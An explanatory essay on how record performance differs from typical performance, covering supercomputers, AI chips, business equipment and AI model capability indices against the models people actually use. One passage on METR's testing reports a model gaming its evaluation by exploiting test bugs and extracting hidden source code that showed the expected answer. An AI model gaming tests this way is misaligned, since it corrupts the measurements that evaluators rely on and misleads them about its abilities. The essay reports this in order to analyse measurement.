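The *Great Eastern* was a similar one-off. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its cargo holds and ran it at a loss. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Its size did eventually prove useful for laying the 1866 Atlantic cable.

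### How more attempts raise the record

A record can rise even if typical performance does not change. Suppose many teams build machines whose scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A single machine has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 130. The chance that 100 machines all fall short is 0.977 to the power of 100, or about 10%, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one will beat 130.

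In general, if F(x) is the chance that one attempt scores x or less, the chance that the best of n independent attempts scores x or less is

P(best ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

This gives the following expected results.

| Attempts | Expected average | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 123 |
| 100 | 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 158 |

Nobody in this example has learned to build a better machine. If the differences come only from luck on the day, the record holder will average 100 when its owners retest it, but the record will stay at 149 or 158.

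If results follow a bell curve, each tenfold increase in attempts raises the best result by less than the one before. In fields where a rare attempt can be many times better than a typical one, the best result may keep rising quickly as people try more often.

The effect is too small to explain the Cornish record. The number of reported engines grew from 29 in 1813 to 61 in 1838, which would raise the expected best only from about 130 to 135 with the bell curve above. The best Cornish duty more than tripled, and average duty also rose, so engineers were building and running better engines.

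The timing of records provides another test. If attempts are independent and drawn from the same distribution, each of the first n is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the nth attempt sets a record is 1/n. The expected number of records after n attempts is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 after a thousand attempts and reaches ten after about 12,400. If people make attempts at a steady pace, records should soon become rare.

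### Forecasting records in video games and machine learning

Real records often arrive much faster than steady random attempts would produce them. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) examined speedruns, in which players try to finish a video game as quickly as possible. It showed that under steady random attempts, the number of tries between records should grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. In the speedrunning data, the waits stayed roughly constant or lengthened slowly. A growing number of attempts could explain this, but Erdil and Sevilla thought the theory could fit almost any series if that number could be adjusted freely.

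They instead modelled the size of each improvement directly. If R(t) is the time of the tth record in a game, the typical improvement is

ln(R(t)/R(t+1)) = A·t^β

where A sets the size of the first improvement and β is a negative number that sets how quickly later ones shrink. Each game has its own A and β, but the model assumes that they vary around averages common to all games, so a game with few records can borrow information from the others.

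The data covered 1,731 records in 25 speedrun categories. In the model fitted to the first 50 records in each category, the first improvement is typically about 8%, the tenth about 1% and the fiftieth about 0.2%. About a third of individual improvements differ from the typical size by a factor of nearly three or more.

The model's forecasts were modestly more accurate than always predicting no improvement. When Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the size of later improvements, the average error was 0.59%, against 0.77% for the no-improvement forecast. A moving average of recent improvements did slightly worse than the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. These tests assumed that a new record would occur. In a harder test, they predicted the record eight weeks ahead, which also required forecasting when records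 would fall. The error there, calculated in a way that penalises large misses more, was 3.17%, against 3.99% for predicting no change.

The authors then applied a similar model to machine-learning benchmarks, standard tests on which researchers compare AI systems. The data contained 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. The model had an average error of 10.6% when predicting the last known improvement on each of 254 benchmarks, compared with 16.9% for predicting no improvement. But predicting no improvement was bound to be wrong every time, because the test included only cases in which an improvement had happened.

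Erdil and Sevilla concluded from their estimates of β that the benchmarks were far from saturation, the point at which scores can hardly improve. If β is below −1, the improvements add up to a finite total and the records level off at a limit above zero. The average β was −0.93 for speedruns, close to that boundary, and −0.57 for benchmarks, which meant that benchmark improvements were shrinking much more slowly. They also estimated that at most about one improvement in fifty should be ten times larger than recent ones.

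The speedrun data give reason to doubt such estimates from short series. Using only the first ten records in each category gave an average β of −1.30, which implies a limit, but using fifty gave −0.93, which does not. No benchmark in the study had more than fourteen records, so the β estimated for benchmarks could also have changed with more data. The researchers expected improvement to slow as error rates approached the lowest possible level.

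Progress since 2023 supports their view that AI had plenty of room to improve. By late 2026, AI models had largely solved many benchmarks, including some that had been difficult only a year earlier. This support is indirect because many of those benchmarks are newer than the study's data. These results also show how quickly a benchmark record can stop measuring progress, since scores near 100% can barely rise even if the models keep getting better.

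## Supercomputers and computer equipment

Computer speed, unlike a benchmark score, has no 100% ceiling. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers with the same kind of test since 1993. Each edition gives the fastest, average and slowest speeds on the list, so we can follow all three over more than thirty years.

### How the list works

By the late 1980s, manufacturers were selling machines of very different sizes as supercomputers, so counting them had become meaningless. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) explains that the list's organisers therefore chose to rank the 500 fastest by measured speed and publish a new ranking every June and November. They rejected manufacturers' estimates, which were often outlandish and sometimes described machines that did not work.

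The test, Linpack, makes a computer solve n equations with n unknowns. The usual method subtracts multiples of one equation from the others until each unknown can be worked out in turn. This takes about ⅔n³ arithmetic operations, so

speed ≈ ⅔n³ ÷ running time

The June 2026 list, compiled by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), has the Chinese machine LineShine in first place. It solved 37.6 million equations, which takes about 3.6 × 10²² operations. At its measured speed of 2,198 petaflop/s, the run must have lasted about four and a half hours. (A petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second. A teraflop/s is a thousandth of that and an exaflop/s is a thousand times as much.)

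Most scientific programs run more slowly than Linpack. Each year the Gordon Bell Prize goes to an outstanding scientific application on a supercomputer, and from 1993 to 2014 the winners averaged half the speed of that year's Linpack leader. The winners' speeds grew by 85% a year and the leaders' by 89%, so Linpack speeds were higher than useful performance but grew at about the same rate.

### Leader, mean and last place

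According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the 500 machines on the June 2026 list had a combined speed of 18.73 exaflop/s, or a mean of 37.5 petaflop/s. The slowest ran at 2.66 petaflop/s. LineShine was 59 times as fast as the mean and 826 times as fast as the slowest machine.

We measure the lag from the date when the leader of an earlier list first passed each of these speeds. The Japanese K computer passed 2.66 petaflop/s in June 2011, fifteen years earlier. China's Sunway TaihuLight passed 37.5 petaflop/s when it took first place in June 2016. Strohmaier's *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (2018) gives its speed as 93.0 petaflop/s. The table repeats the calculation for two older lists, using a combined speed of 293 teraflop/s for 2002 and the 361 petaflop/s that eWeek's *Supercomputing Trends* (2015) gives for mid-2015. Speeds in the table are in teraflop/s.

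| List | Leader | Mean | Last | Leader ÷ mean | Leader ÷ last | Lag of mean, years | Lag of last, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2002 | 35.9 | 0.59 | 0.196 | 61 | 183 | 5½ | 6½ |
| June 2015 | 33,900 | 722 | 165 | 47 | 205 | 7 | 9½ |
| June 2026 | 2,198,000 | 37,500 | 2,660 | 59 | 826 | 10 | 15 |

The leader was about sixty times as fast as the mean in both 2002 and 2026, but the mean's lag in years almost doubled because the leaders' progress slowed. A sixtyfold increase takes about six and a half years at 89% growth a year, but thirteen years at 37%, the leader's annual growth rate between June 2016 and June 2026.

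These lags are approximate because the record rises in large steps. TaihuLight's predecessor had held the record since June 2013, at 33.9 petaflop/s. If the 2026 mean had been a tenth lower, it would have lagged the record by thirteen years instead of ten.

The bottom of the list fell much further behind. Strohmaier and colleagues calculated that performance rose about 1,000-fold every eleven years before 2008, and that at the later rate it would rise only about 100-fold in the same time. In the eleven years to June 2026, the speed of the top machine rose 65-fold, while the speed of the last machine on the list rose only 16-fold.

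Part of the earlier slowdown came from slower growth in the number of processors per machine. In a typical new supercomputer, that number grew by 29% a year until 2008 but by only 7% a year afterward, while the speed of each processor kept rising by about 45% a year. By late 2025 the old trend would have produced a leader with a theoretical peak of about 8 exaflop/s, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). The actual leader, the American El Capitan, had a peak of 2.8 exaflop/s. HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024) reports that Strohmaier told a conference in 2024 not to expect a ten-exaflop machine by 2030.

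### How one machine moved the mean

Between November 2025 and June 2026, the list's combined speed rose by 3.74 exaflop/s, with 59% of the increase coming from LineShine, a Chinese machine. The mean speed rose by 25%, but would have risen by about 10% without LineShine. Someone who looked only at the mean could therefore have mistaken the effect of one machine for rapid growth worldwide.

The ten fastest machines supplied 53% of the combined speed. The hundredth machine ran at 21.85 petaflop/s, which was below the mean, so at least 400 of the 500 were slower than the mean. The median was about 6.75 petaflop/s, the speed of a German system in 250th place, and less than a fifth of the mean. The K computer had passed that speed by June 2011, so the median machine was fifteen years behind the record.

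Some slow machines are new, however. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, ranked only 445th in June 2026, but it did more calculations per watt than any other machine on the list and 41% more than LineShine. It used recent chips, though far fewer of them. Much of the gap between the leader and the median comes from differences in budget.

### Fewer new machines

Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 machines were new in each edition, a replacement rate of about 76% a year. At that rate, the replacement model predicts an average age of 1.3 years, and the actual average was 1.26. In 2018 more than a quarter of the machines in each edition were still new, according to ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023), but by November 2025 the number of new machines had fallen to 45.

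The November 2026 TOP500 list had only 27 new machines, the fewest ever "by a wide margin" (TOP500, 2026). The ten fastest machines were the same as in June. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives a combined speed of 19.57 exaflop/s, up 4.4%, and a speed of 2.857 petaflop/s for the 500th machine, up 7.3%. The mean was therefore 39.1 petaflop/s. The fastest new machine, South Korea's HANGANG, ranked twelfth with 342.6 petaflop/s, equal to about 40% of the increase in combined speed.

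The leader's advantage over the mean narrowed slightly, from 59-fold to 56-fold, because no machine beat LineShine. But the gap will widen if replacement stays this slow while the leaders keep improving. In the replacement model, with the frontier growing by 37% a year, the average settles at 71% of the newest type's performance if owners replace 190 machines per edition, a lag of 1.1 years. If they replace only 27, it settles at 25%, a lag of 4.3 years. One unusual edition may overstate the change, but even with 45 new machines per edition, the average would settle at only 36%.

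Slow replacement explains only a fourfold gap. The actual gap is much larger, mainly because most buyers order machines far less powerful than the record holder. The 45 systems that joined the list in November 2025 had an average theoretical peak of 33 petaflop/s, compared with 2,821 for El Capitan. Even if owners had replaced every other machine on the list with a typical new system, El Capitan would still have been far ahead.

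In ITPro's *The long goodnight*, McIntosh, who worked on the British supercomputer Isambard 1, recalls that supercomputing centres used to buy a new machine about every three years because the old one had become hopelessly uncompetitive. Now a three-year-old machine still compares well with new ones, so owners keep it longer, as Salter's theory predicts.

### Machines missing from the list

Owners submit results to the TOP500 voluntarily, and The Next Platform names China's national laboratories and a centre at the University of Illinois among those that refuse. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese machines and 163 American ones in November 2026. These refusals probably explain part of the difference. Including any missing machine fast enough to qualify would push a slower one off the list, so the true last-place, median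 and mean speeds must be at least as high as the published ones.

The record can also be out of date. LineShine first appeared on the TOP500 list in June 2026, in first place (TOP500, 2026). Meuer and colleagues give 2025 as its year of installation, yet El Capitan still led TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) list with 1,809 petaflop/s. The published record may therefore have been too low for up to a year and a half. The delay could also have been very short, because *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) describes early reports of a second building phase that ran from April to mid-June. The list does not show how long the delay was, and the same problem arises with AI models that laboratories have not released.

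Commercial AI clusters are a much larger omission. Microsoft's Eagle, which ranked seventh in June 2026, is one of the few very large ones on the list. Its core count implies it has about 14,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that by January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s, or over a thousand Eagles. 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of that capacity at the end of 2025.

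Many of these clusters would rank poorly on Linpack even if their owners submitted results, because it requires 64-bit numbers. AI work mostly uses shorter, less precise numbers that chips can process much faster. In a second test, which allows shorter numbers, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflop/s and LineShine came fourth with 7.9. SoftBank's CHIE-4, built with recent Nvidia AI chips, ran that test 24 times as fast as it ran Linpack. Which machine holds the record therefore depends on the kind of arithmetic people care about.

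### The newest AI chip and the average one

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips are in service mainly from companies' finances. For Nvidia, it divides the revenue from each chip model by an estimated price. It estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, about 70% of capacity at any time is less than a year old.

By January 2026 Nvidia's newest chip, the B300, brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A B300 does roughly two and a half times as much low-precision arithmetic as an H100, which came out about three years earlier, so the best chip improved by about 36% a year. The number of chips must have grown about 2.4-fold a year to account for the rest of the growth in total capacity.

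At those rates, under the replacement model for a growing stock, the average chip has about three quarters of the newest chip's performance and is one year behind it. If total capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, the average chip would have two thirds of the newest chip's performance and be 1.3 years behind. In these two cases, the average chip would equal between 1.7 and 1.9 H100s, compared with 2.5 for the newest.

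This rough estimate assumes that every buyer gets the newest Nvidia chip. Google, Amazon and others supply more than a third of total capacity, and many of their chips are less powerful, which would lower the average. Retirements hardly affect it, because Epoch AI thinks a chip probably lasts three to six years, and at 2.4-fold growth only about 7% of all chips ever sold would be more than three years old.

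The average AI chip lags the best by much less than the average supercomputer does, even though some supercomputers use the same chips. Companies have bought so many AI chips so recently that the average one is close to the best. Few institutions can afford tens of thousands of chips at once, so the average supercomputer is far behind the leader.

### New and average equipment in the United States

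Economists have made a similar comparison for all business equipment, from tractors to software. *Investment-Specific Technical Change in the US (1947–2000)* (Cummins and Violante, 2002) estimated how much more productive new equipment was than the average equipment in use.

Cummins and Violante measured progress through prices. If a new personal computer costs the same as one sold five years earlier but has ten times the computing power, the price of a fixed amount of computing has fallen by 90%. The economist Robert Gordon had calculated such quality-adjusted prices for 22 types of equipment from 1947 to 1983. For most types, they worked out how Gordon's prices had differed from the official ones and used this relationship to extend his series to 2000. For computers and software, they relied mainly on official prices, which already accounted for improvements in quality.

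Their index of the newest technology, q, is the price of consumer goods divided by the quality-adjusted price of equipment. To find the average, Q, they added up past purchases, subtracted wear, and divided the stock measured in units of quality by the same stock measured in consumer goods. The gap is then

(q − Q)/Q

If new equipment scores 140 and the average is 100, the gap is 40%. The gap was about 10% in the 1950s and 20% in the 1960s. It stopped growing in the 1970s, then rose to 40% by 2000. The earlier figures are approximate, since the paper also gives 15% for 1975.

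The main cause was that the rate of improvement in new equipment rose from about 3% a year before 1975 to 5% afterwards and more than 6% in the 1990s. Most of this increase came from firms shifting spending towards computers, software and communications equipment. Computers improved by 23.5% a year over the whole period. Physical wear stayed at roughly 10% a year, so owners were not replacing worn-out equipment any faster.

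The replacement model gives almost the same gaps. Equipment wore out at 10% a year and its quantity grew by about 5%, so new purchases made up roughly 15% of the stock each year. Dividing improvement of 3% by 15% gives a gap of 20%, and dividing 6% by 15% gives 40%. This agreement does not independently confirm the estimates, because Cummins and Violante used much the same bookkeeping to calculate their average.

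The average was about six years behind new equipment in both the 1960s and 2000. Supercomputers showed the opposite pattern after 2002, when the mean's lag in years nearly doubled while its performance gap stayed about the same.

The gap also varied widely between industries. In the late 1990s it was 55% or more in the top tenth of industries and 20% or less in the bottom tenth. In communications it was 60 percentage points wider than in farming, forestry and fishing. Heavy investment didn't always narrow the gap. During the 1990s investment boom, it stayed about constant for information technology and grew by 5 points for equipment as a whole.

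The rate of improvement is the most uncertain figure. Cummins and Violante's average, estimated from prices, was 4% a year, but studies that used the output of individual factories found 12% to 18%. If those studies are right and new purchases still made up 15% of the stock, new equipment was around twice as productive as the average.

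## The best AI models and the models people use

Economists use quality-adjusted prices to compare tractors and software on one scale. Comparing AI models also requires a common scale, because the tests that separated good models from bad ones in 2023 are now too easy to separate the leaders. Two options are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Both provide a series of record scores, but neither has a standard average for deployed models. The available estimates weight models by text processed, users, tasks or published studies, and they differ on how far the models in ordinary use trail the best ones.

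### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from scores on many benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On an invented benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.2, a model with ability 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88% and one at 170 scores 98%, so the second ten-point gain in ability raises the score much less than the first. To get round this, Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together. This also lets it compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

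Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. These numbers are arbitrary, so differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not. A model that scores 165, for example, is not 10% better than GPT-5.

These are some of the steps in the record, from the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026.

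| Release | Model | Record ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had been gaining 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated it at 90%, less than the increase from 6 to 14 points. The estimate depends on where one splits the series, but both analyses found a large acceleration.

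Fable 5 still held the record in mid-August 2026, when the trend line was at 164.5. By November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index, according to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*. Extending the trend line gives a record of about 169 in early December.

Individual scores are uncertain by about three points, or two to three months of progress. Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and two other models released within seven weeks of it scored 161.6 and 161.1, so the index cannot reliably identify the best of the three. Scores also change slightly when Epoch AI adds data. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in the earlier analysis to 153.1 in the later one.

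One company's scores can speed up more than the record does. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR review which found that Anthropic's models had gained ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The published scores are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and by 22 a year from then until Fable 5. But the record also rose by 18 points a year in the second period, and Anthropic began that period three points behind it, so some of Anthropic's gain was catching up.

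### METR's time horizon

METR's unit is easier to picture. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, times them, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a curve for each model, which has the form

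P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and k is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of four hours succeeds on half of four-hour tasks and on 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. The horizon describes how hard a task is. The models themselves usually finish several times faster than people.

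GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days. At that pace the horizon grows sevenfold in a year.

The two record series agree closely. When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. With the index rising 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 130 days. The check is partly circular, since the 5-point rule came from comparing the two series, but it suggests that they have not diverged since.

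However, some increases in the horizon are harder to achieve than others of the same proportion. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the fast growth in the early chart came from models crossing this 2-to-30-minute range.

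### When the best model outgrows the test

By the spring of 2026 the leading models could do most of METR's tasks, and METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. With few hard tasks left, the results depended more on the analysis. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones much less. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 12.

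Cheating made the problem far worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it exploiting bugs in the test more often than any other public model evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how such runs are treated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
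|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | outside the reliable range |

GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the February record on the first row and beat it more than twentyfold on the last. METR considered none of the three measurements robust, and concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. So for a few months, no one could tell from AI's best-known record series whether the record had been broken.

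In November, METR published a replacement with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This fits the older figures. Going from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes to 40 hours takes just over four doublings, or about fifteen months at that rate, and GPT-5 came out fifteen months earlier.

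The new set also includes work without a checkable answer, where the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A record on checkable tasks therefore probably overstates what the same model can do when nobody can define success in advance.

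### New releases and the text people pay for

Someone who always switched to a new model would not be at the frontier, because most new models don't set records. Epoch AI scored 17 models released between 1 July and 13 August 2026. Their mean score was 155.1, which was 7.4 points below the record. The record had reached 155.1 in December 2025, so the average new model was about seven months behind at release. Many of the 17 were designed to be small and cheap.

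OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies, publishes weekly rankings of the models its customers use, measured in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026) combined these rankings with scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester with its own index of model ability. In the week of 10 August 2026, the average score, weighted by tokens, was about 23% below the score of the best model available anywhere.

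The 23% gap between the best score and the average is easier to interpret as time. In August the best score was 63 and the average was about 48.5, a difference of 14.5 points. The best score had been 37 at the start of November 2025, so it had risen by 26 points in a little over nine months, or about 2.8 a month. At that rate, a rise of 14.5 points takes 5.2 months. An intermediate reading gives nearly the same result. The best score was 56.3 in late May, and a straight line from November to May passes 48.5 in early March, five months before the August snapshot. Either figure could be off by a month or two because the best score often jumps by three to five points at once.

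More than half of the shortfall came from the record holder's absence from OpenRouter's list of popular models, rather than from how customers chose among the models on it. The average was about 10% behind the best model on the list, so that model must have scored about 86% of the overall record. Price is one likely reason the record holder was missing. The six models that carried 80% of the ranked traffic cost about $0.50 per million tokens on average, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5.

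Tunguz's other well-known figure, that 84% of tokens go to models outside the top tier, covers an earlier period, November 2025 to May 2026. The top tier means models within 10% of the week's best score. In those months, a 10% gap amounted to less than two months of progress, so a model that was the best in the world at New Year could fall outside the top tier by spring. The figure shows that few tokens go to the very newest models, but it isn't evidence that most go to weak ones. The top tier's share did fall, from 17.5% in the first thirteen weeks to 14.6% in the last thirteen.

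Weighting by spending would move the average closer to the record. Tunguz cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, showing that a month after launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens but 11% of spending on Anthropic's models.

The largest uncertainty is the traffic that never passes through OpenRouter. Tunguz acknowledges that the rankings leave out everything customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies that want the strongest model often have a contract with its developer, so leaving them out makes the average look too low. The rankings also miss hundreds of millions of people who use these companies' free chatbots, often with lighter models, which has the opposite effect. If the missing traffic were nine times as large as OpenRouter's and averaged 90% of the record, the overall shortfall would be 11%, or a lag of two and a half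 months. If it averaged 65%, the shortfall would be 34%, or seven and a half months. Five months is a reasonable estimate for OpenRouter's customers, who are mostly developers, but the lag for all users could be 50% shorter or longer.

### How deeply people use what they have

OpenAI uses the term *capability overhang* for the gap between what AI tools can do and what a typical user does with them. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measured this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working on a problem, before it answers. Even among subscribers to the same plan, the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus, a power user (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user.

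Power users used almost three times as much reasoning per message, so the rest of the difference in their total use must come mainly from sending more messages, perhaps two to two and a half times as many. OpenAI employees used 15 times as much reasoning as the median subscriber. Even among active users of the business version, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis.

The sevenfold figure compares one group of users with another, so it does not directly measure the gap between what the model can do and how people use it. OpenAI points out that even a power user may fall far short of what the model can do. The comparison also leaves out everyone on the free plan, who probably use less reasoning, and the heaviest users, who pay for a more expensive plan. And many people ask questions that need little reasoning, such as how to halve a recipe.

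In its report, OpenAI says people should make more use of a product that it sells. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* describes the report as partly advertising, and notes that people who have never used data analysis may have no data to analyse. The report also promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme that sells the company's services to governments. OpenAI links heavy use to productivity through a survey in which workers who used advanced features said they saved more time. That correlation could arise because people whose work is better suited to the features both use them more and save more time.

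The raw difference in usage is still believable, and other evidence points the same way. Only a small fraction of users regularly turn on reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). This matters because versions of one model can differ more in capability than successive generations do. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the quicker GPT-5.5 Instant twelve days apart in the spring of 2026, and they scored 161.7 and 143.6 on the ECI. The record had passed 143.6 in March 2025, so someone who used only Instant on its release day was thirteen months behind the record.

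### Weighting by what people ask for

The economist Tyler Cowen suggested another kind of average in Marginal Revolution's *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*. He would measure AI progress with a basket of the things people ask AI for, such as legal advice, homework help and travel plans, much as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of the goods people buy. He would weight each item by the time people spend on it or, better, by what they would pay for it.

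Cowen expected such a measure to show enormous progress since late 2022 and much slower progress from now on. Models learned to answer everyday questions early, and once a model answers them correctly, it has little room to improve. Difficult benchmarks show the opposite pattern, because the early models failed nearly everything on them. An invented example illustrates this with the percentage of tasks done correctly for two kinds of task.

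| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Basket with 10% hard tasks | Basket with 50% hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 0 | 45 | 25 |
| Current | 95 | 20 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Future | 99 | 80 | 97.1 | 89.5 |

On a set of mostly easy tasks, the first improvement adds 42.5 points and the second adds only 9.6, while on hard tasks alone they add 20 and 60. Someone who tracked only the mostly easy set would conclude that progress was nearly over just as the hard tasks became possible.

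The last column shows what happens if people give models harder work once the models can do it. With half the basket made up of hard tasks, the two gains are almost equal and the slowdown disappears. Cowen also noted that, as with any price index, the answer depends on whether one uses the old basket or the new one. The 2025 basket was certainly easy. In Epoch AI's poll that year, 58% of people who had used AI in the past week had looked up information with it, while 18% had used it for technical tasks. Some users' baskets have since changed quickly. In *AI adoption and use*, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling about every month in the autumn of 2026. These researchers are far from typical, but their usage suggests that a fixed basket will go out of date first for the people who use AI most.

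Epoch AI asked how much frontier progress matters to someone who mainly uses AI to look things up. Models that do well on coding have also tended to do well on reasoning and finding information, so typical users may benefit from advances they would never ask for. If that correlation weakens, frontier records and deployed averages could diverge.

### What published studies test

Doctors, lawyers and officials often learn what AI can do from academic studies. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the models in those studies were behind the best. They searched an academic database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026, found 112,303 that mentioned large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and kept 18,574 that evaluated one. For the 12,668 papers where they could calculate a gap, they compared the tested model's ECI with that of the best model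 publicly available at the time of the test.

The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by 4.07 points a year. That gap equals nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, or 21 months at the pace of 6 points a year before the first reasoning models. The papers span both periods, so the typical lag is somewhere between the two.

Most papers do not say when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that did state it and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and seven months. Part of the difference from the full set of papers may come from the estimates, because dating a test too late makes the best available model look further ahead than it was. At 14 points a year, dates six months too late would account for the whole difference. But researchers who report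 their test dates may be more careful about choosing a recent model, which would make the smaller figure too low for the literature as a whole. The gap appears with or without the estimated dates, but its size depends on them.

The gap can grow even if researchers are not getting slower. With a constant lag of nine months, the gap is 4.5 points when the record rises by 6 points a year and 10.5 points when it rises by 14. Faster progress at the frontier could therefore explain much of the increase, just as it widens the gap in the replacement model.

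Some of the gap comes from testing a cheaper version of a current model. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, scored 6.7 points below Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released on the same day. The studies may also test a model below its full ability. Among full papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on.

The median gap leaves out the time between testing a model and someone reading the results. Suppose researchers test a model 3.52 points behind the best, publish a year later, and a doctor reads the paper six months after that. At 14 points a year, the record has risen by another 21 points, so the paper describes a model 24.5 points behind what the doctor could use that day. For most readers, the wait for publication matters more than the choice of model, and the larger and smaller medians lead to much the same conclusion.

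Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested, which makes the mistake easier. Their example is a 2026 paper that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, and concludes that AI fails at diagnosis. In March 2026 that model was almost 32 points below the record, which had been above its level for nearly two years.

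The studies' conclusions may still be right. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, which might also fail some of the tasks. A hospital may also still be using an old model. In that case, a study of that model can be a fair guide to deployed systems even if it understates what AI can do, as long as readers know which model it tested.

### The gap inside one model

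Even someone who always uses the record-holding model will not get record performance every time. In November, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), met the standard it expects of employees.

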